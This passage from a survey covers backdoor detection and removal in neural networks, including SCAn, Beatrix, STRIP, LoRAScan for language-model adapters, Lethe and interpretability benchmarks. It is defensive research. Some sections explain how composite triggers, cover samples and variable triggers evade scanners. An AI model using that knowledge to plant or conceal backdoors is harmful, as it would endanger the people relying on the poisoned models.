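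Reese and colleagues compare weight analysis and trigger inversion in their final report on TrojAI. Weight analysis was fast and performed best on small models with reference sets. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too small to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power, but they call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. They also found that a detector designed for one kind of model often failed on another, and the teams had to do substantial work to move from images to text.

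### Why language models are harder to scan

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem and say the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection "computationally infeasible". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 4,000 years. An image search can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount and follow the improvement, but a text search cannot adjust a token this way because tokens are discrete.

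The defender also doesn't know what output the trigger produces. A scanner for a traffic-sign model can try all 43 labels, but a backdoored language model might insert a particular sentence, switch to German or run a command, so the defender has to decide which behaviours to look for.

How easily such a search finds a composite trigger depends on the cover samples in the training data. Huang and colleagues planted a trigger made of two words, one in the instruction and one in the input. Without cover samples, the input word alone activated the backdoor. A defender who suspected the right output could find that word by testing the vocabulary one token at a time, which takes 50,000 tests. With the full set of cover samples, neither word worked alone, so the same scan would find nothing and the defender would have to test 2.5 billion pairs of words.

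Even that would miss some triggers. Reese and colleagues mention abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as newer kinds of trigger, and Wen and colleagues used a length condition, which doesn't depend on any particular word.

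## Detecting a backdoor from training data and incoming inputs

A defender who has the training data, or can check inputs as they arrive, doesn't have to guess what a trigger looks like. If an attacker has poisoned the data or is using the backdoor, some of the defender's samples already contain the trigger, and the defender needs to tell them from clean ones. The early methods all depend to some extent on trigger dominance, the tendency of a universal trigger to outweigh everything else in an image. They work well on universal triggers and badly on class-specific ones.

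### Looking for two groups in one class

Activation clustering (Chen et al.) is based on the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. A network labels a real speed-limit sign using that sign's own features, but labels a poisoned stop sign using the features of a stop sign plus a sticker, so the two images should have different representations.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its representation of every sample. For each label, the defender compresses the representations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters with 2-means clustering. This algorithm places two centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its points until nothing changes. In tests that included the stop signs with stickers, over 99% of poisoned samples ended up in a different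 cluster from the clean ones.

Because 2-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender needs a further test. The defender can compare the sizes of the clusters, since a clean class tends to split into halves and a lightly poisoned one into a large cluster and a small one. Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer the points lie to their own cluster than to the other. A high score suggests that the class contains two distinct groups.

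The slowest option is to retrain the network without one cluster and use it to classify the images left out. Suppose that cluster contains 200 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 180 of them as stop signs and 15 as speed limits. The labels are probably false, and the source class is probably "stop".

The size comparison would have failed on Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign data. Their 800 mislabelled images nearly doubled the size of a typical class, so it would have split almost evenly, like a clean one. They used the silhouette score instead, so this did not affect their test.

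Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, also looks for outliers within one class. It finds the direction in which the representations of a class vary most and scores each sample by its distance from the class average along that direction. If the trigger causes the largest difference within the class, this direction separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones, and the poisoned samples get the highest scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains.

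Both methods assume that the trigger stands out more than any natural difference between images of the class, which is usually true of a dominant trigger. If the trigger has a weaker effect than the lighting, 2-means may separate dark signs from bright ones, and the darkest and brightest signs may get the highest spectral scores.

### Changing an input to see whether the answer changes

STRIP, a detector by Gao and colleagues, tests one image at a time while the model is in use. It makes many copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different clean image chosen at random, and runs the model on the blends. In one example with handwritten digits, the model gave quite different answers for an 8 blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the same 8 had the trigger in the corner, the model classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

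STRIP measures this variation with entropy. For one output with class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.16, and an output of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has about 1.57. STRIP flags an image if the average entropy over all its blends is unusually low. The defender can set the cut-off using only clean images, by choosing what share of them to wrongly reject. With that share at 1%, STRIP missed less than 1% of triggered images overall in tests on three datasets.

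The model's predictions stay the same across blends only if the trigger works regardless of which image is blended in. A class-specific trigger works only if the features of its source class are also present, and blending weakens them. With 43 classes of similar size, only about one blend in 43 would add another image of the source class.

SentiNet uses an explanation method to find the region of an image that mattered most to the model's answer. It pastes this region onto clean images and counts how many the model misclassifies. A large region could cause errors just by covering the object, so SentiNet also pastes random noise over the same area. If the region causes many errors but the model still classifies the images with noise confidently, the region is probably a trigger. SentiNet therefore assumes the trigger is compact as well as universal.

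### The class-specific test

Tang and colleagues tested these methods on networks with universal triggers and on networks trained with cover samples to have class-specific triggers. They even gave SentiNet the exact trigger instead of making it find the region. The table gives the false positive rate of each method, including their own detector, SCAn, at a true positive rate of 95%.

| Detector | Traffic signs: universal | Traffic signs: class-specific | CIFAR-10: universal | CIFAR-10: class-specific |
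|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, told the source class | | 54.2% | | 11.3% |
| SCAn, whole dataset at once | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, one image at a time | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

For activation clustering and the first SCAn row, the rate is the share of clean classes that the method flags, and for the other rows it is the share of clean images. A detector that guessed at random would flag 95% of clean items if it caught 95% of the items that aren't clean, so on traffic signs the three older methods did only somewhat better than guessing.

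The version of STRIP in the fourth row was given the source class, which a real defender would not know, so that it could blend each incoming image only with images of that class. It still rejected more than half of the clean traffic signs, and two thirds of them when it was required to detect 99% of triggered inputs. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the blending, which destroys some of the source-class features that the trigger needs. A second cause may be that when every blend contains a stop sign, even a clean image tends to get the same answer each time, so its entropy is low.

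STRIP did much better on CIFAR-10, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the dataset's smaller number of classes. With ten classes, about one blend in ten adds an image from the source class. Blending can't be the whole explanation, because activation clustering doesn't blend images and improved slightly more.

The paper gives no figures for spectral signatures. It describes the method as a special version of activation clustering that fails for the same reason. This seems likely, since both methods depend on the main directions of variation within a class, but the argument is weaker evidence than the measured failures in the table.

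### SCAn: one group or two

The older clustering methods examine each class separately. SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer, uses the other classes to learn how much the images of a class normally differ from one another. Photographs of a stop sign vary in angle and lighting, and photographs of a yield sign vary in roughly the same ways. Tang and colleagues therefore write the representation r of an image from class t as

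r = μₜ + ε

Here μₜ is the class identity, which all images in the class share, and ε is each image's own variation. They assume that ε follows the same normal distribution in every class, with a covariance matrix S that describes how far representations spread in each direction. A poisoned class contains two groups with different identities, μ₁ for the clean images and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, but both groups have the same covariance S.

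SCAn first estimates the spread S from a set of clean images. It uses an expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the identities and variations from the current S and updating S from those estimates. It then splits each class in the training data into two groups. Starting from a random split, it estimates an identity for each group, finds the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) that best separates them, and reassigns each image according to which side of the midpoint it falls on. It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

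The last step is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well one group and two groups explain the same data. With a single number as the representation and a variance of s², the statistic is

J = sum of [(r − m)² − (r − m_g)²] ÷ s²

where m is the mean of the whole class and m_g is the mean of the group that contains r. J is large when the images lie much closer to their group means than to the class mean.

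Suppose the clean set gives s² = 1, and two classes have six images each:

| Class | Representations | Class mean | Group means | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, clean | 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10.5, 11, 11.5 | 10 | 9 and 11 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Speed limit, half poisoned | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 12 | 10 and 14 | 28 − 4 = 24 |

Even the clean class has a J above zero, because two means always fit at least as well as one. SCAn therefore looks for a class whose J is abnormally high, using the same median-based index as Neural Cleanse. Suppose three other clean classes have values of 4, 5 and 7. The median of all five values is 6, and the median distance from it is 1. The speed-limit class then has an index of 18 ÷ 1.4826, or about 12.1, which is well above the cut-off of 7.39. (Tang and colleagues standardise J first, but this doesn't change the index if every class has the same standardisation.)

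The variance from the clean data is essential. If the images in a class normally had a variance of 4, the poisoned class would have a J of only 24 ÷ 4 = 6, and a clean class with that wider spread could easily have the same J.

In a real network, S makes this adjustment separately for each direction. A gap of 1 in a direction where images normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 counts as much as a gap of 5 where the standard deviation is 1. Ordinary 2-means treats the first gap as five times smaller. This probably explains how SCAn can separate groups that overlap on a two-dimensional plot, since such plots show only the directions with the most variation.

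### How well SCAn works and what it needs

Tang and colleagues first planted class-specific backdoors in twelve models, using four triggers on each of three datasets. The datasets covered 43 classes of traffic sign, about 1,000 classes of everyday object and the faces of nearly 650,000 people. In every model, the target class had a far higher index than the clean classes, often by orders of magnitude.

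The larger test used 1,376 traffic-sign models. The table's false positive rate of 0.15% means about one wrongly flagged class for every 16 models, because each model has 42 clean classes. Tang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave 95% detection. They could do this only because they knew which classes they had poisoned. Every detector in the table had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a real defender might not find such a good cut-off.

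SCAn needs clean images to estimate the normal spread. For the twelve models, the clean set was 10% of the dataset, but in a further test 0.3% was enough. SCAn still found the target class even when up to 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were contaminated.

It also needs enough poisoned images. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, a later analysis shows that, under SCAn's own assumptions, J in one dimension comes to roughly

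J ≈ (n₁ × n₂ ÷ N) × (μ₁ − μ₂)² ÷ s²

for n₁ clean images and n₂ poisoned ones in a class of N. In the example, this is (3 × 3 ÷ 6) × 16, or 24. With one poisoned image among the six, it would be (5 × 1 ÷ 6) × 16, or about 13.

SCAn's dependence on the number of poisoned images is a minor problem for a training set that contains hundreds of them, but a serious one for live inputs. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn must receive about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more. Someone using a backdoor to pass a face-recognition check could get in dozens of times before then. SCAn is also slow on live inputs because it updates its analysis for every new image. In the *Beatrix* comparison, it took 13.58 seconds per traffic sign, against 0.04 seconds for STRIP.

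Detection is harder when a backdoored model has several target classes. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss some target classes once a model had eight or more triggers, each with its own target. When the clean data equaled 18% of the training set, SCAn could handle 21 targets among the 43 classes. Once most classes are targets, the median comes from poisoned classes, so comparing classes with it no longer works.

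Tang and colleagues argue that an attack on so many classes would be noticeable. When they targeted more than half of the ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. But the many-to-many backdoors of Schneider and colleagues targeted all 1,000 classes with success rates above 95% and no loss of clean accuracy, so a defender can't rely on a drop in accuracy to detect attacks on many classes.

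### Where shared variation breaks down

The assumption of shared variation is most natural for faces and traffic signs, where every class consists of the same kind of object, but it isn't exact even there. In the face dataset, classes for people with both baby and adult photographs had a higher index than other clean classes because their images formed two groups, though the index was still well below that of a poisoned class. SCAn also succeeded on everyday objects, which should fit the assumption less well because photographs of teapots and dogs vary in different ways.

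The *Beatrix* paper raises two further objections. In a statistical test, about 60% of the features in a network's representations did not follow a normal distribution, so SCAn's model is only an approximation, though it may still be good enough for detection. The more serious objection is that SCAn relies on a difference between the means of the two groups, and some triggers leave little difference.

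The paper tested this with backdoors whose trigger pattern varies from image to image, like those of Nguyen and Tran. On traffic signs, SCAn's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.2% for ordinary universal triggers and 36.9% for these variable ones.

In Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, each class-specific trigger had a single source class, so its poisoned images all showed the same kind of sign. This suits a model with two groups. A trigger with seven source classes could produce seven poisoned groups in the target class. Two groups would probably still describe that class better than one, but the advantage might be smaller.

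### Beatrix: features that occur together

Beatrix looks for unusual combinations of features, which can reveal a triggered image even if each feature has its usual average strength. Each channel in an inner layer of an image network records how strongly some feature appears at each position in the image. For every pair of channels, including each channel paired with itself, Beatrix multiplies the two channels' values position by position and adds up the products. The resulting table is called a Gram matrix.

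Suppose one channel responds to red and another to round edges, and the image has only two positions. If the red channel has the values (1, 0) and the round-edge channel has (0, 1), they are never active at the same position, and their entry is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. If both channels have the values (1, 0), their entry is 1. Each channel has the same average in both cases, so a method that compared only averages could not tell them apart.

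Beatrix also raises the values to higher powers before multiplying them, which gives strong responses more weight. It then compares each entry with the corresponding entries for clean images of the predicted class. An entry is in the allowed range if it is within ten median absolute deviations of the median, and the image's score is its average deviation outside these ranges. The defender sets the cut-off so that, for example, 95% of clean images pass.

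Beatrix tests whether a class is a target by comparing the images it has flagged with those it has passed. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution or equal spreads. The main experiments used 30 clean images per class, though eight were enough to identify the target class.

On traffic signs with variable triggers, Beatrix identified target classes with an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for SCAn. On ordinary universal triggers, Beatrix scored 96.8% and SCAn 96.2%. Beatrix is also much faster at checking live inputs because it compares each image with fixed ranges and doesn't have to collect triggered images first.

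The paper describes class-specific backdoors but doesn't test Beatrix on them, so there is no measured result to compare with SCAn's 0.15%. Beatrix may well detect them, because a Gram matrix could reveal an unusual combination of sticker and stop-sign features.

The Beatrix paper tests the aeroplane-and-car trigger of Lin and colleagues, which makes a CIFAR-10 model output "bird". Beatrix flagged the bird class and none of the other nine. For individual images, it detected 92.11% of poisoned samples while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.969. Neural Cleanse and ABS did much worse on the same kind of backdoor, but they had no triggered images to examine.

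It's less clear what Beatrix detected, because it may have responded to the join between the two half-pictures, which ordinary photographs lack, as well as to the combination of objects. Testing it on joined pictures of two birds, and on natural photographs that show both an aeroplane and a car, would separate the two explanations.

Beatrix's comparison between classes fails if every class is a target, as SCAn's does, although the unadjusted scores were still mostly higher than those of clean classes. In the Beatrix paper's tests on CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled training and knew how the detector worked could make it ineffective, but only by lowering the model's clean accuracy to about 70%. Later papers report attacks that defeat SCAn and Beatrix.

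### Screening prompts for a language model

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Many people customise a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone else has trained. Wherever the adapter attaches, one matrix compresses the model's internal activity into a few numbers and a second matrix expands them again. If the base model comes from a trusted company and the adapter from a stranger, any backdoor is probably in the adapter.

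LoRAScan measures the strength of the compressed activity for each token of the prompt. If M is the highest value and a is the average over all tokens, the score at one attachment point is

M × ln(1 + M ÷ a)

For a ten-token prompt with a value of 2 for one token and 1 for each of the others, the score is about 2.1. If the highest value is 4 instead, the score rises to 5.6. If all ten tokens have a value of 4, the score is 2.8 because no token stands out. A short spike in activity, such as a trigger word might cause, therefore raises the score more than equally strong activity across the whole prompt.

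Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. LoRAScan then rejects any prompt whose average score at those points is far above normal. It detected 98.49% of triggered prompts using these points, 81.24% using all the attachment points and 54.94% using a random 5%.

These figures come from 75 adapters, covering five base models, three harmful behaviours and five kinds of attack. One kind used a composite trigger, whose keys all had to appear in a particular order. Another planted several triggers in one adapter, and each worked alone. The other three used a word or a phrase as the trigger.

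Obidov and Guo pool the five kinds of attack in their main results. LoRAScan missed 188 of 12,475 triggered prompts, and each kind of attack accounted for 2,495 of those prompts. Even if every miss came from the same kind, LoRAScan missed at most about 7.5% of the prompts of that kind.

| Kind of attack | Triggered prompts | Lowest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Composite trigger | 2,495 | 92.5% |
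| Several independent triggers | 2,495 | 92.5% |
| All five kinds | 12,475 | 98.49% (measured) |

The 92.5% detection rate for composite triggers is calculated as if all 188 missed prompts contained one, so the true rate is probably higher. The rate for an individual adapter could be lower. In one combination of model and behaviour, LoRAScan missed 49 of 1,000 prompts, 200 of which had a composite trigger. If all 49 were among those 200, LoRAScan detected 75.5% of the prompts with composite triggers.

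A composite trigger doesn't necessarily weaken the spike. If two of the ten tokens in the example had a value of 4, the score would still be 5.0. But if each key caused a spike on its own, LoRAScan would also reject harmless prompts that contained just one key. A full test should therefore include clean prompts that contain only part of the trigger.

LoRAScan wrongly rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. Its cut-off would reject only about 0.1% if scores followed a normal distribution, so real prompts vary more than the 40 used for calibration. ONION, an older detector that looks for words whose removal makes a text more natural, detected 72.10% of triggered prompts and wrongly rejected 5.6% of clean ones. LoRAScan works only if the defender can observe the adapter's internal activity, so it can't help someone who sends prompts to a model on another company's servers.

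### Removing the backdoor without finding the trigger

Rejecting triggered inputs leaves the backdoor in place. Purification methods are meant to remove or weaken it, but two that Tang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had little effect on class-specific backdoors. One lowered the attack's average success rate from 76% to 74%, and the other from 98% to 92%.

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense for language models called knowledge dilution. The defender trains a clean model on a small trusted dataset, less than a tenth the size of the original training data, and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. This should weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's output. Lethe also adds neutral explanations of the prompt's keywords, so that a trigger word makes up a smaller share of the input.

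The tests of Lethe cover five language models and eight attacks, including the two-word composite trigger of Huang and colleagues. Lethe's paper calls this a "multi-trigger" attack, although both words must be present at once. It reports that Lethe is highly effective against such triggers and removes them more thoroughly than earlier fine-tuning methods or changes to how the model generates text. Its best-known figure, a reduction in attack success of up to 98%, is the best result among the advanced attacks, not an average for composite triggers.

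Only someone who knows every key can measure this reduction, so an ordinary user can't check whether the purification has worked.

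## Finding triggers with interpretability tools, and failures nobody planted

A detector can show that a model contains a backdoor without identifying the trigger. Interpretability tools are meant to show people what a network has learned, through pictures, heat maps or words. Planted triggers are convenient for testing these tools because the tester knows what a correct explanation would be.

### Why the benchmark has two kinds of trigger

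A test set can reveal only failures caused by features it contains, and a tool that explains how a model handles the test images has the same limit. If no image shows a fork, neither the test set nor the tool will reveal that forks make the model fail. A planted trigger resembles such a hidden failure, except that its cause is known. Casper and colleagues therefore judge a tool by whether its output helps a person name the trigger.

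They also argue that some failures come from a single confusing feature and others from a new combination of features. For example, a cat might mislead a network in any picture, or only in a picture of an envelope. A benchmark with only universal triggers would miss the second kind of failure, so they made half of their patch and style triggers class-specific, using one cover sample for each poisoned sample.

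Only four of the twelve triggers in the ResNet-50 were class-specific. The natural-object triggers were the weakest but are probably the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet learns associations between objects and classes.

### Heat maps compared with an edge detector

An attribution tool produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer for one image. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of these tools a large advantage by running them on images that already contained a patch trigger. They scored each heat map by its correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

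A simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the image and ignores the network, served as the baseline. Most of the tools did not clearly beat it. Five did modestly better on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently on both networks tested. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes.

The score is somewhat harsh, because if a network recognises the smiley by its eyes, a map that marks only the eyes is right but correlates poorly with the whole patch. Still, a tool that does no better than an outline of the picture is little help in debugging a model. Occlusion has its own weaknesses, including with sets of features. If an image contains two copies of a trigger, covering only one of them may not change the network's output.

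### Asking people to name the trigger

Feature-synthesis tools construct inputs that push the network towards a chosen class, without needing an image that contains the trigger. Trigger inversion works in much the same way, but feature synthesis aims to produce a picture that a person can recognise. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own.

For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger and chose the matching trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods.

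| Method | How it makes a picture | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a mask and pattern, like Neural Cleanse with extra penalties | Among the worst |
| Fourier feature visualisation, two versions | Builds an image from waves to activate a neuron strongly | Among the worst |
| Pattern-network visualisation, output neuron | Uses a small image-making network to activate the target class's neuron | Among the best |
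| Pattern-network visualisation, inner neurons | Does the same for neurons linked to the target class | Worse than the output neuron |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch directly | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Adjusts an image generator until its patches fool the classifier | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Selects pieces of real photographs | Among the best |

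With the best method, people found the right answer 49% of the time. They did slightly better with the pictures from all nine methods combined, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked reliably on style triggers.

A multiple-choice test can also make a useless picture look informative. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, but the group suspects that the noise sometimes looked more like the correct option than like the others. Scores a little above 12.5% are therefore weak evidence that people recognised anything.

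Pictures of inner neurons probably did worse because a network usually represents a trigger across many neurons. Visualising neurons one at a time also produces features that have little to do with the trigger.

### SNAFUE: searching for harmful combinations

People often find machine-made patches hard to describe, and can't tell which part of a patch affects the network. SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings, looks for ordinary images that have a similar effect. It has four steps:

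1. Make ten artificial patches that cause the network to confuse a source class with a target class.
2. Compute the network's representations of these patches and of 265,457 natural images.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose representations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that the network already associates strongly with the target class.
4. Paste each one into source-class images and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

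In comparing representations, SNAFUE gives more weight to features that the artificial patches share. If a feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ across the patches, its weight is

w = 1 − σ/μ if σ is at most μ, and w = 0 otherwise

A feature with values 4, 4 and 4 on three patches gets a weight of 1. A feature with values 0, 0 and 12 has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 6.9, so it gets a weight of 0. SNAFUE also gives more weight to patches that fool the network more successfully.

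The result pairs a pasted object with a source class, similar to a class-specific trigger, but no one planted it. One network classified envelopes as cartons when a cat was pasted into the image, and tandem bicycles as tricycles when a young child was. Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in the dataset. Other errors seem to come from the network's representations, such as classifying images with black-and-white birds as killer whales.

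SNAFUE reproduced all nine known attacks of this kind on ImageNet without human help. In a wider search, the group paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches they found, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%, after subtracting the errors the network made without the patch. Of the patches cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% reached that rate, so 6.9% is quite high for images chosen to show something else.

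The method did much worse on unrelated classes. When the group tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches reached a 50% success rate. SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is among its candidates. When the group added the four planted patches to the collection of natural images, SNAFUE ranked the correct patch in its top ten for only two of the four.

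### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network. Competitors had to beat the 49% record on the twelve known triggers and identify four secret ones. The network therefore contained sixteen triggers, which together presumably caused the loss of 2.9 points in clean accuracy.

The secret triggers were all natural objects that worked on any class, with success rates from 17.6% to 40.0%. The table gives each entry's wrong guesses.

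| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Found | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Found | Basket | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Found | Found | Found | Found |

Yun's team set the new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the image-generator method, and Nicolson's TextCAVs also found all four secret triggers. Both methods compared the backdoored network with an unpoisoned one. This probably helped, because several wrong guesses were natural associations with the target class, which an unpoisoned network would also have. For example, boxing gloves go with a punching bag, and a barrel looks rather like a drum.

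TextCAVs makes the comparison with words. It converts a word into a direction v in the network's internal activity and computes

sensitivity = g · v

where g is the direction of change that raises the target class's score fastest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "grass" is (1, 0) and "spoon" is (0, 1). If g for "lawn mower" is (0.5, 2) in the backdoored network and (0.5, 0.1) in the clean one, the sensitivity to "grass" is 0.5 in both. The sensitivity to "spoon" is 2 in the backdoored network but 0.1 in the clean one, so "spoon" is the likely trigger.

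### Universal and class-specific triggers compared

Reese and colleagues report what share of people recognised each trigger from the pictures made by FEUD, their programme's entry. FEUD reconstructs a patch, captions it and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural.

| Trigger | Works on | Attack success | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley patch | Any class | 95.8% | 82% |
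| Clownfish patch | Any class | 93.3% | 92% |
| Green star patch | Wallets | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry patch | Red wolves | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jaguar style | Any class | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant-skin style | Any class | 100% | 5% |
| Jellybean style | Piggy banks | 96.0% | 27% |
| Wood-grain style | Ladles | 82.0% | 5% |
| Fork | Any class | 30.8% | 85% |
| Apple | Any class | 38.7% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Any class | 37.2% | 88% |
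| Doughnut | Any class | 42.8% | 76% |

FEUD averaged about 45%, the second-highest in the competition, so Yun's team must have been the only featured entry to beat the old record of 49%.

The universal patches averaged 87% and the class-specific ones 31%. Universal styles averaged 9% and class-specific ones 16%, both close to guessing. Because every natural-object trigger was universal, the overall averages of 56% for universal triggers and 24% for class-specific ones are misleading as a comparison.

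Two patches of each kind are too few to show that the class condition caused the difference. FEUD's caption for the green star included the phrase "green star shaped object", so the method had found the right feature. The survey's other options may have been harder to rule out for that trigger than for the smiley or clownfish.

The original benchmark also leaves out much of the difficulty of finding class-specific triggers. When Casper and colleagues tested methods that paste features into images, they used images from the correct source class. A user who didn't know that class would have to search for it as well as the trigger.

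A trigger's success rate also poorly predicts how easily people can recognise it. The fork trigger changed fewer than a third of the network's answers, but 85% of people recognised it, while the elephant-skin style worked every time and only 5% recognised it.

### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Ordinary training data can also teach a network to rely on a feature that has no necessary connection with the class. Reese and colleagues give the example of satellite photographs in which schoolyards often have football pitches and military bases rarely do. A network trained on these might label a base with a pitch as a school, so someone could hide a base by building a pitch there. This weakness is called a natural trojan, though Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" because no attacker created it.

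Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such weaknesses in 56 downloaded models, 40 of them image classifiers. They looked for a change g that sends images to a target class t without altering them too much:

minimise over g: average of loss(F(g(x)), t) + λ · (D ÷ β)ᵇ

Here D measures how much g changes the image, β is the limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the number of changed pixels for a patch and a distance between internal features for a colour filter. If b is 10, a change at half the limit gives a penalty of 0.001λ, but one 20% over the limit gives 6.2λ. The search can therefore use most of the allowed change but is unlikely to go far beyond it.

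A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made one ordinary ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The patch covered 0.9% of each image, compared with 4.6% for a planted patch in another model. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review classifier's prediction for 90% of test reviews.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, but these were all patches, whereas the new search covered many forms of trigger. The table gives the average success of universal natural triggers on 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the best result for each model.

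| Form | Average success |
|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Pattern and position that vary by image | 83.6% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Warping | 31.5% |
| Half-image mixture | 99.95% |

The mixtures correspond to the composite triggers of Lin and colleagues, but they are weak evidence of a hidden flaw, much less convincing than the small patches. This is because they replace half the picture with features of another class, which might also change a person's answer. Tao and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

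The dataset appears to be the main cause of these unplanted failures. When triggers made to work on three CIFAR-10 networks were tried on networks with different designs, most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This suggests that the networks had learned similar misleading features from the same images. An attacker may therefore be able to find a trigger on a public model and use it against another model trained on the same data.

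Some defences designed for planted backdoors work poorly on natural ones. STRIP missed at least 20% of triggered inputs on 17 of 20 models with universal pixel-pattern triggers, and on 19 with class-specific ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that natural triggers use the same features as clean images, so blending in other images, as STRIP does, disrupts them.

Retraining a model on freshly generated patch triggers worked better. It reduced the success rate of natural patches from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Retraining had no effect on the half-image mixtures.

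### Whether natural triggers cause false alarms

A scanner that searches for a small pattern can find a natural one and wrongly report a backdoor, a problem EX-RAY tries to solve. How often this happens depends on the models and on how well the scanner tells natural triggers from planted ones.

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that the best detectors from at least half the teams in their programme had misclassified as backdoored. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. They tended to have undergone stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed images. In one text round, half of them had also been trained on the same dataset, out of 11 possible ones. The analysis can't show that natural triggers caused the errors, because unusual training could have confused the detectors in other ways.

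A more direct test used traffic-sign models from the programme's eleventh round. The testers optimised patches that resembled the planted triggers in size and position. In some poisoned models, this recovered the planted behaviour. Once they excluded these cases, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining patch that matched the planted triggers in size and position worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

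Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's results. This seems hard to reconcile with Tao and colleagues' 93.82% patch, but the models differed. The traffic-sign networks had some protection against adversarial attacks, and their patches had to work in simulated rain and fog, so the conclusion may not hold for an ordinary network downloaded from the web.

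Reese and colleagues also tried to identify natural vulnerabilities directly from a model's errors. They grouped satellite images of one class by a property such as the time of day, then compared the groups' error rates, p and p′, using

z = (p − p′) ÷ √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where n and n′ are the group sizes and p* is the error rate for both groups together. With 100 images in each group and error rates of 20% and 40%, z is about −3.1. With 1,000 in each, the same error rates give −9.8.

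For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rest with a z-score of magnitude 14.3. This is strong evidence of a difference but doesn't measure how large it is, because z also grows with the number of images. The method assumes that time of day is independent of other properties such as location, which may be false for satellite photographs. The group did not test whether models with high scores cause more false alarms, leaving that for future work.

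### Planted behaviours in language models

Much less is known about natural trojans in large language models. The 14 text models that Tao and colleagues tested all had natural triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80%, but they were trained for specific tasks such as classifying reviews. Reese and colleagues discuss harmful responses that a chatbot might learn from biased text, but their experiments used deliberately poisoned models, so they don't show how common natural trojans are. In tests with five prompts per trigger, a poisoned model gave higher attention scores to its own trigger word than a clean model did.

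They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If a model has learned a separate trigger feature, adding the trigger should change which features are active more than it does in a clean model. The overlap between the features active with and without the trigger fell in some layers of the poisoned model, but adding an unrelated control word had the same effect. The test compared only one poisoned model with one clean one, so it doesn't rule out the approach.

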